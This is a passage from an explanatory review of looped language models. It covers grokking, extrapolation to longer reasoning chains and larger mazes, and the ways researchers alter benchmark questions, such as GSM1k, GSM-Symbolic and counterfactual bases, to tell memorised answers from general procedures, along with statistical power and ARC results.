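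This delay is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term in *Grokking* (2022) after training networks on small sets of examples generated by simple rules. In some cases, a network's accuracy on new examples rose from chance to perfect long after it had fitted its training examples. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before this happened. The modular addition network described earlier also grokked. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that ordinary models also learn to answer two-hop questions reliably only through grokking, though Kohli and colleagues note that those models never combined reserved facts successfully.

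Grokking makes it risky to judge an architecture from a single point in training. A tester who stopped the four-pass model at 100 epochs would have concluded that it could only memorise. It is also unclear whether grokking would happen with standard data, because large language models see most of their training text only a few times rather than thousands.

The long delay may not be necessary. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on rule-based tasks where it normally occurs. They trace it to the overall size of a network's parameter values. A network with large values can fit its training examples but do badly on new ones, and may improve only as further training changes the size of those values. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) argues against treating grokking as the sudden discovery of a general way to reason.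 In the models it examined, the path for combining familiar facts formed early in training. The late improvement may therefore come from connecting more facts to that path.

### Chains longer than any in training

Kohli and colleagues tested depth extrapolation using 200 entities and 10 relations. They started with single facts and two-hop questions. Once a model answered 95% of new two-hop questions correctly, they added three-hop questions, and so on. A model that always ran six passes in training learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one that ran eight learned up to 16.

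With the same number of passes as in training, none of the models coped well with longer chains. With extra passes, the six-pass model reached 17 hops and the eight-pass model 24. Only models trained with more than four passes benefited from the extra passes. To check that the eight-pass model wasn't ahead just because it had seen longer chains, the team trained new models on chains of up to 12 hops. The six-pass model then reached 14 hops and the eight-pass model 19. Ordinary models with 8, 16 or 24 layers didn't extrapolate to longer chains at all.

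A model trained with a varying number of passes needed more than 1.3 million updates to master four-hop chains, but few more to reach 19 hops. After it had learned 20-hop chains, as few as 50 updates on 21-hop chains alone raised its accuracy on them above 90%. The later lengths should not have been so much easier to learn if the model had been storing each length separately. Kohli and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty lies in finding the rule for combining facts.

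An earlier version of the experiment gave a seemingly stronger result because the models could use a shortcut. Models trained on up to 40 hops did well at 80, but when the team replaced parts of a model's internal state, they found that its answer depended mostly on the last few relations in the question. This shortcut is possible when different people can share a doctor or teacher, because chains from different starting points then merge, and after enough hops the starting point hardly matters. The team rebuilt the data so that no relation led from two entities to the same one, which kept the chains from merging, and the models no longer did well at 80 hops.

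### From small mazes to large ones

Earlier work on depth extrapolation used image-processing networks rather than language models. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained looped networks on small problems and ran them for more loops on larger ones. One task was to compute prefix sums modulo 2, where each output digit is 1 if the input up to that point contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, 0, 0, 1, the answer is 1, 1, 1, 0.

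Both looped and ordinary networks scored above 99% on new strings of 32 digits, the training length, so testing only at that length would have shown no important difference between them. On strings of 40 digits, looped networks got more than 90% right when they ran extra passes. Ordinary networks got at most 53% right, even with up to 528 layers.

The team also trained networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. A looped network with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more passes raised this to over 70%. But more passes could also spoil an answer. In one example, the network marked the correct route for two passes and then changed a few squares. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "overthinking" for when a network's answers get worse because it runs too many passes.

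Bansal and colleagues made two changes. They fed the original problem back into the block on every pass, so the network could not lose it. During training, they also ran the block a random number of times, kept the resulting state, and taught the network to improve that state over another random number of passes. As in Geiping and colleagues' later model, the network could not rely on a fixed number of passes.

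With these changes, a network trained on 32-digit strings solved 97% of 512-digit strings, compared with 0% for the earlier design. After training on 9×9 mazes, the improved network solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. No network could solve mazes that large without receiving the input on every pass. With the input but without the new training method, accuracy was 83%. The improved network also solved 74% of a set of 201×201 mazes, and most of the failures had only one wrong pixel.

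They also changed the networks' internal state partway through a run. When they replaced the state for one maze with the state for another, the network still solved the maze in its input. When they set the whole state to zero after 50 passes, it solved the maze again from scratch. Stored answers to small mazes could not produce this behaviour on larger ones.

Even so, success on larger mazes doesn't mean a network can solve mazes in general. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied other features as well as size and found several kinds of failure. More varied training data fixed some of these failures but didn't help with larger mazes. A network might, for example, learn to fill in dead ends until only the route remains. That works at any size if the maze has a single route, but not if it contains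 loops.

### Why the loop needs to see the input again

A calculation shows why it matters to feed in the input on every pass. Suppose the state is one number, s, the input is u, and each pass replaces s with 0.5s + u. If u is 3 and s starts at 0, the state becomes 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6. If u is 5, it approaches 10. These limits are called fixed points because another pass leaves them unchanged. They depend on the input, and if the state is disturbed, later passes move it back towards the same limit.

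Now suppose the input only sets the starting value of s, and each pass halves s. Whether s starts at 3 or 5, it shrinks towards 0, so the input is gradually lost. If each pass doubles s instead, the state grows without limit.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a more general version under mild assumptions. If a network receives the input only at the start, it almost always has only isolated fixed points, so the input can only determine which of them the network reaches. If the network receives the input again on every pass, its fixed point can change smoothly with the input. In the one-number example, if each pass computes as + bu and a is between −1 and 1, the fixed point is bu/(1 − a). The closer a is to 1, the more sensitive the result is to the input and the longer it takes to settle.

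Labovich also shows that rescaling the state after each pass makes stable behaviour easier to achieve. In experiments with small looped models, the best version with rescaling beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess puzzles. Networks without repeated access to the input solved none of the 512-digit prefix sums. These conditions don't guarantee success, because a stable network can still settle on a wrong answer. The theory also doesn't show that a network will reach the right fixed point from its starting state.

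A model can also extrapolate to some extent without a fixed point. Kohli and colleagues' models received the input only on the first pass, yet they handled longer chains when given several extra passes. Adding the input to every pass did not stop their accuracy from eventually falling, so the remedy that worked for mazes doesn't work for every task.

### When extra passes don't solve longer problems

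*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) tested looped models on three kinds of problem, including deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. Chen let information travel along only one link per pass, so a correct answer about a five-link route needed at least five passes. After training on routes of up to five links, the model solved routes of eight links but was no better than guessing at ten. An ordinary model scored 77% at six links and was no better than guessing at eight.

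Looping mattered less for nested true-or-false expressions. After training on up to eight levels of nesting, the looped model scored over 90% at 14 levels. But on expressions deeper than those in training, it averaged 95%, while an ordinary model with 6.4 times as many parameters averaged 97%. On chains of family relationships written as sentences, the looped model trained on up to five steps, and its accuracy was close to chance by nine.

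Chen's models received a signal indicating the current pass. In preliminary experiments by Geiping and colleagues, models with such a signal could not extrapolate, but Chen's results show that some can. Replacing the signal with zeros or random values on passes beyond the training range changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the model seems to have relied little on the signal there.

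The way Chen graded the model during training mattered more. When Chen also graded the prediction after every pass, the model scored 65–70% on 12-link routes after one pass. It could not yet have had the necessary information, so it must have been using clues such as how densely the points were connected. Training accuracy rose from 87.6% to 96.9%, but accuracy on ten-link routes fell from 84% to about 50%, which is chance. The pressure to answer early had encouraged a shortcut instead of the longer procedure.

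### What happens when Ouro runs for longer

The Ouro models provide a test at a much larger scale. Zhu and colleagues trained the final models with four passes and tested them with up to eight. They tested both the base models and versions that were trained further on worked solutions and write out their reasoning before answering. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems in mathematics and science.

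| Passes | 2.6B reasoning model, OlympiadBench | 1.4B reasoning model, OlympiadBench | 2.6B base model, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 2.2 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 68.6 | 59.7 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 75.6 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| 4 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.8 |
| 7 | 57.6 | 69.0 | 72.9 |
| 8 | 39.3 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The larger reasoning model lost almost half of its score between four and eight passes, while the base model lost little on MMLU. This may be because the reasoning models write long solutions, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. If extra passes added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each token, about 37% of 10,000-token solutions would be free of serious mistakes from the extra passes.

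The smaller reasoning model may have held up better because of its training history. It ran eight passes for the first 3 trillion training tokens. The team then copied its 24 layers to make the 48-layer model, which trained with only four passes. With eight passes, the larger model has an effective depth of 384 layers, twice the maximum that either model used in training.

Ouro's internal state also doesn't settle. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared the internal states of four looped models after each pass with their states after 128 passes. The states of three models, including Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter model, quickly approached a fixed point, but Ouro's kept drifting. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) found that extra passes reduced Ouro's accuracy but not the accuracy of two models that settle.

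Differences in design help to explain this. Ouro carries only its state from one loop to the next, while Geiping and colleagues' model also adds the original input on every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) studied eight models from four families and found that those that receive the input again improved or levelled off with extra passes, and random disturbances to their state did no harm. In models that only carry the state forward, disturbances could ruin the answer or leave the model unable to write coherent text, and the versions with reasoning training got worse with each additional pass.

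Researchers disagree about whether looped language models should converge to a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes running the loop until the state almost stops changing, instead of choosing the number of passes in advance. But *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) points out that a model trained with a single number of passes predicts best with that number, while training over a wide range leaves less training at the number it will use. Ouro's design may therefore have made it more accurate at four passes but less stable beyond them.

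### Does failure to extrapolate show memorisation?

Ouro answered the same questions at four and eight passes, so the test measured the effect of running the model for longer, not whether it could solve longer problems. With the same parameters, Ouro scored 76.4% at four passes. Extra passes can damage an answer whether the model recalled it or worked it out, so the decline doesn't show that Ouro memorised its answers.

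Kohli and colleagues' results show an unstable procedure more clearly. After each pass, they measured how far the correct answer scored above the highest-scoring wrong answer. In every model, this lead grew and then shrank. Its peak was lower for longer chains, so the models had less room for error on the problems that needed the most passes. Training with a varying number of passes slowed the decline.

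Chen's route-finding model failed for a different reason. Extra passes didn't help it with ten-link routes, but they didn't make its answers to shorter ones worse. A wider model could solve ten-link routes, so the smaller one seems to have lacked capacity, even though its procedure was stable.

In both cases, the models answered many new questions within the range of lengths they had trained on, which they couldn't have done by recalling answers. Their failures on longer problems show that their procedures had a limited range, like the modulo-7 algorithm that subtracts 7 only once. Memorisation would be a better explanation if a model also failed on new problems of a familiar length, however many passes it used.

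## Which changes to a question reveal recall?

A tester who can see only a model's answers can check for memorisation by changing a question so that the same procedure gives a new answer. This works for both looped and ordinary models. If looped models rely more on procedures, they should lose less accuracy than ordinary models when the questions change. None of the studies below made that comparison, but their methods and mistakes show how to make it.

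### Writing a fresh copy of a test

OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in 2021, so many models have probably been trained on some of its questions. To measure how much this raises their scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k. A model that works out its answers should do equally well on both sets, while one that memorised part of GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k.

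This only holds if the copy is as hard as the original, so the team tried to match the difficulty. Annotators wrote the problems without help from language models, aiming for a set number of solution steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. It also matched the sizes of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the copy may be slightly easier.

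The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the copy. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on it at almost every size, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination explained only part of its original score. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if its training data includes some of the answers.

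A fresh copy of a test can expose memorised answers, but it may miss narrow rules, because a set of rules that works for GSM8K could also work for the similar problems in GSM1k. Newer models may also have trained on GSM1k, which its team promised to publish by June 2025 at the latest. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, so the two tests are of little use for comparing the models of 2026.

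### Changing the names and numbers

Altering existing questions takes less work. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and a program filled in each template 50 times. All 50 versions of a problem need the same steps. The paper also tested harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an added clause that was meant to have no effect on the answer. It tested 25 models, four of which are in the table.

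| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a question lowered the models' accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

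The drops in accuracy from new names and numbers are weak evidence of recall. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) found that only three of the 25 models did statistically significantly worse on the altered questions, and one did significantly better. They also noticed that the altered questions could be harder. One original problem was about 62 toys, but its template only allowed totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums in that problem right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated difference was less than a point.

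Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and allowed for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant drop. The altered questions contained larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt to look for causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that it had been making calculation errors. Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the examples began by listing the known quantities, so it may have been matching numbers to the wrong quantities. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All of these models are small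 and date from 2024 or earlier.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant on their critics' statistical assumptions, but reply that averages are the wrong measure. They argue that anyone who can solve a problem should solve it whatever the names are, so a model should get either all the renamed versions of a problem right or none of them. Gemma2-9B didn't do this. But a model that follows a sound procedure and sometimes makes mistakes would fail this test too.

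### Adding a clause that shouldn't matter

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that it was significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

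Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a sign that models turn phrases into operations without understanding them. But a reader might assume that the question mentions the small kiwis for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this second explanation. The original questions with irrelevant clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions and GPT-5.5 judged whether each could reasonably affect the answer. GPT-5.5 classed only 117 as irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses said that a later review had confirmed that three of a player's baskets were two-pointers, not three-pointers, which could well change the player's total.

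On all 945 questions, the drops were about as large as in the original study. On the 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from no loss. The GPT-4o version tested was the one available when the original paper came out, so its smaller drop must come from the choice of questions rather than from two years of progress.

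However, this filter may remove the questions most likely to cause mistakes, because a clause that one language model is likely to use by mistake may also look ambiguous to another. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would provide a more independent check.

### Keeping the task but altering the rules

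A more drastic change keeps a familiar task but alters its rules. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches 9. In 27 + 62, the right column adds up to 9, so it becomes 0 and carries 1. The left column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also 9, so the answer is 100. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses this sum to illustrate an experiment from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). A model that recalls the ordinary sum will answer 89, while a model with a general procedure for addition only has to carry at 9 instead of 10. The tester should leave out sums such as 12 + 13, which is 25 in both bases.

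Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 two-digit sums in five bases and asked it to work step by step. They also asked it which number comes after a given number, to check that it could count in each base.

| Base | Sums correct, no examples | Sums correct, 16 worked examples | Next number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
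| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most sums in that base wrong. When given no examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so they are probably common in the training data too. When the knights and bishops swapped places in chess, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

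Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. There are 72 two-digit numbers in base 9, and therefore 5,184 ordered pairs to add, so 16 examples can't provide a table of answers. GPT-4 must have been able to apply a fairly general procedure that it had often failed to use without examples. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

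Those results describe a model from early 2023. More recent tests alter facts instead of rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models on problems whose premises contradict known facts. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion.

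*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changes the entries in a database but keeps the wording of each question and the steps needed to answer it. This makes it a better-controlled comparison than base 9 against base 10. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy didn't fall on questions that required looking up a single entry. It fell by 10.1 points on questions that combined information from several places and by 18.9 points on the hardest questions, from 77.0% to 58.1%. Stronger models' accuracy also fell, but by less.

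So remembered facts still influenced the answers of at least some models in 2026. But GPT-5.4-Mini may not have recalled its answers to the original questions. It may have followed the same procedure in both versions and made the same number of slips. A remembered fact could then correct a slip when the data was real, but could only add errors when the data was altered.

### Altering puzzles after training

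In all of these tests, nobody outside the developers knew what the models had trained on. Xie, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) by training models on their own puzzles and then altering the puzzles.

Their puzzles are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ivy says "Max is a knave" and Max says "We are both knights". If Max were a knight, Ivy would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Max is a knave and Ivy is a knight. Now suppose Max says "Exactly one of us is a knave" instead. If Max were a knave, this statement would be false, so Ivy would be a knave as well. But Ivy would then have told the truth about Max, which a knave can't do. So Max is a knight and Ivy is a knave. The same method of reasoning now gives the opposite answer, so a model that had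 memorised the first puzzle would get the second one wrong.

The team trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each group size from two to eight people. They then changed a statement, or part of one, in a way that gave a different solution. They summarised the results with a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency under alteration)

Consistency is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the alteration. Its consistency is 60%, and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, which corresponds to the 36 puzzles it solved originally but fails once they are altered.

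A model can score low because it solves few puzzles, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it reasons well. With 10% accuracy and the same consistency, the score would be only 0.04. A model can also get a moderate score without memorising anything. If it has an 80% chance of solving any puzzle, old or new, its consistency is also 80% and its score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Such random slips can't produce a score above 0.25, provided the altered puzzles are no harder. The models scored about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles, which is strong evidence of memorisation. Scores were also generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones.

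### Memorising and reasoning can grow together

Xie and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can improve while its memorisation score rises. As they trained Llama-3-8B further, both its memorisation score and its consistency increased. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| Stage of training | Accuracy | Consistency | Memorisation score | Solved both before and after alteration |
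|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 30% | 0.28 | 12% |
| Late | 95% | 50% | 0.475 | 47.5% |

The late model has memorised more puzzles, but it can also solve nearly four times as many in both forms.

Accuracy on new puzzles rose too. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Guessing would solve one in 256, and there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model can't have stored the answers. It also improved on puzzles with fewer people. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B improved even though every answer in its training set was wrong about at least one person, possibly because it learned from the parts that were right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve under those conditions, but it did when at least half of its training answers were fully correct.

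Memorisation and accuracy on new puzzles grew over the same period, unlike in grokking. A high memorisation score doesn't rule out that the model learned a general procedure, so testers also need to measure accuracy on new puzzles.

The kind of change matters too. When the puzzle stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models got almost everything wrong, and Llama-3-8B's memorisation score reached about 0.8. But the models may have failed because they kept the usual meanings of "knight" and "knave", rather than because they had memorised the puzzles. A model that solved each puzzle correctly under the usual definitions would fail in the same way.

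### Puzzles of rising difficulty

A tester can also make the same puzzle larger until the model fails. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this with four kinds of puzzle by adding discs, checkers, blocks or people crossing a river. They compared models that write out long reasoning with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both fell to zero accuracy on large ones. The team saw the collapse on large puzzles as a fundamental limitation, since a general procedure for moving discs should work for any number of them.

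*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, objected that the models may have run out of room for their answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty.

Output limits matter in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the answer for 15 discs would be over 300,000 tokens long. River-crossing puzzles can become impossible as they grow. Under the classic rules, a boat with three seats can take five couples across but not six, so a model's failure to solve the six-couple puzzle doesn't measure its ability.

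Even without these problems, a sudden collapse doesn't show that a model has no procedure. A model that follows the same procedure at every size and makes the right move 99.9% of the time has an 88% chance of completing the 127 moves for seven discs without a mistake. That chance falls to 36% for 10 discs and under 2% for 12.

The reply recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that generates the moves. This would avoid the output limit, but many programming textbooks contain a short program for the Tower of Hanoi, and a model could have memorised it. A less familiar puzzle, or a new restriction on the moves, would make a better test. The tester should also confirm that every puzzle has a solution and that the answer fits within the model's output limit.

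### When the altered question is harder

Changing a question can make it harder without the tester noticing. Larger numbers did this in GSM-Symbolic, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their arithmetic test, because sums in base 9 have more digits on average and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Counterfactual questions can also add a step. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, GPT-4o scored 93.1% on maths problems with a changed value, but 68.6% on versions where it also had to infer something hidden. The extra step could explain that difference without any recall.

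People also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Most adults would add slowly and make mistakes in base 9, but that wouldn't show that they had memorised every sum in base 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would answer correctly given enough time, but didn't test this. A fair comparison would test people under both the usual and the unfamiliar rules, and give both people and the model time to practise. GPT-4's improvement with worked examples suggests that practice can remove much of the gap.

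Another control is a model that can't have seen the original questions. If it loses as much accuracy on the altered questions as the model being tested, the altered questions are probably just harder. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B as controls because each was either released before GSM8K or trained only on earlier data. They found little difference in accuracy between the two sets of problems. However, these models solve so few problems that a difference in difficulty might not show.

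### How many questions does it take to show a small drop?

Chance alone can move a score by several points. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. Scores from 72 to 88, within two standard deviations of the expected 80, would be unremarkable.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on the original questions and 75% on the altered ones. The number of questions needed in each condition is approximately:

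n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (80% power). The first term is 2.8², or 7.84. The term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, and dividing it by 0.05² gives 139. Multiplying 7.84 by 139 gives about 1,090 questions per condition.

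GSM1k, with 1,205 problems, is just large enough for this. With 100 questions per condition, the drop would have to be about 18 points, from 80% to 62%, to be detected. The 117 filtered questions in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* are enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but a drop of 3 or 4 could easily go undetected.

Asking each question in both its original and altered form reduces the number of questions needed, because only those whose result changes tell us about the drop in accuracy. If 8% of questions go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 5 points, and about 340 pairs are enough to detect that.

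Writing new question templates adds much more information than making more versions from the same ones. The 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic come from 100 templates, and a model that fails one version of a problem is more likely to fail the others. If results on versions of the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 questions would provide about as much information as 196 independent ones.

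Comparing two architectures takes even more questions. Suppose a looped model scores 80% on both versions, while an ordinary model falls from 80% to 75%. If each model and version gets separate questions, the tester would need about 2,100 questions in each of the four groups to show that the ordinary model's score drops more.

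## What does success on problems nobody has seen show?

Most of the altered questions in the previous section required applying a familiar procedure to new names, numbers or facts. A harder test uses problems whose rules the model has never seen, so the model has to work out a procedure before applying it. Success on many such problems would be evidence of a meta-strategy. Researchers have built puzzles and games for this purpose, and in 2026 AI systems also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

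### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence if the developers knew the task in advance. They can make the system as skilled as they like by building in their own knowledge of the task or by giving it unlimited practice. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

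The result also depends on how much the new tasks differ from earlier ones and on the range of tasks the tester chooses. Human intelligence has a limited range too. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

To compare learners fairly, a tester has to know what knowledge they started with. Chollet therefore wanted tests to require only the knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Such a test can't use language, arrows or chess pieces. Chollet added that nobody should use it to assess systems that start with more knowledge. Language models do, so even a perfect score can't show how efficient they are in Chollet's sense, though it can still show whether they can find an unfamiliar rule.

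### Puzzles with a different rule each time

Chollet's own test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of hand-made puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, which are pairs of grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid, and only an exact match counts. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, with numbers for colours:

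| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Second demonstration | 2 3 0 | 0 3 2 |
| Test | 4 0 5 | ? |

The first demonstration fits the rule "move everything two cells to the right", but the second doesn't. Both demonstrations fit "mirror the row", which gives the answer 5 0 4. Swapping the two end cells gives the same answer. The two rules give different results only in a wider row, where mirroring turns 1 2 3 4 into 4 3 2 1 and swapping the ends gives 4 2 3 1. So a solver can get the answer right without having found the intended rule. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a model can reuse the rule it inferred in closely related cases.

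The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and an annual contest, now calls the original set ARC-AGI-1 and has released a harder one, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later the best entry solved 91.25%, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). These scores don't include efficiency, which Chollet wanted to measure. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

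### Two very small looped networks

If having few parameters and doing a lot of computation makes a network more likely to learn general procedures, very small looped networks should do well on these puzzles. In 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with 7 million, both did. TRM has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as Geiping and colleagues' looped language model. Neither HRM nor TRM is a language model. Both learned only from puzzles, and they predict a whole grid at once without writing out intermediate steps.

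*Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) explains how the loops work. HRM has two modules, each with its own internal state. The low-level module updates its state several times while the high-level state stays fixed. The high-level module then uses the result to update its state once, which gives the low-level module a new starting point for the next cycle. TRM does both jobs with a single two-layer network.

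During training, the model makes a prediction at each stage of this process, and the training program corrects each one. To save memory, HRM's program computes each correction from only the last update of each module. Ge and Liao compare this to image generators that learn to remove noise from a picture a little at a time, because the network only has to learn how to improve an answer.

HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with a training set of about 1,000 examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model of the time, scored 34.5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. However, the training program made about 1,000 versions of each puzzle by recolouring, rotating, mirroring and shifting the grids, so the network trained on around a million examples.

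### Where the tiny networks' scores come from

The ARC Prize Foundation and, separately, a team including Ge and Liao tested whether HRM's success came from its two-level design. They compared it with a one-level network that looped a single eight-layer block instead of two four-layer modules. Ge and Liao report that the one-level network did about as well on sudoku. In other experiments, reusing one layer within each module reduced HRM from 27 million parameters to 7 million without lowering its sudoku score. These results support the premise that a network can reuse one operation many times without needing a separate layer for each use.

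The TRM paper also found that fewer layers sometimes helped the network solve new puzzles when training data was scarce. This agrees with the experiments on repeated text, where adding passes caused less overfitting than adding parameters. But Ge and Liao think larger training batches and longer training probably mattered more than most design details.

It is less clear how much repeated refinement helps. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a public version of TRM that the Foundation had used to check its score. It solved 38.25% of the 400 puzzles after one recursion step and 40.5% after four. Running it for longer than in training made no difference. One step can include several passes through the small network, so a single pass may not be enough. The loop may also have helped the network learn, even if the trained network gains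 little from the later steps. The training method may explain the early answers, since Chen's route-finding model also learned to answer early when Chen graded it after every pass.

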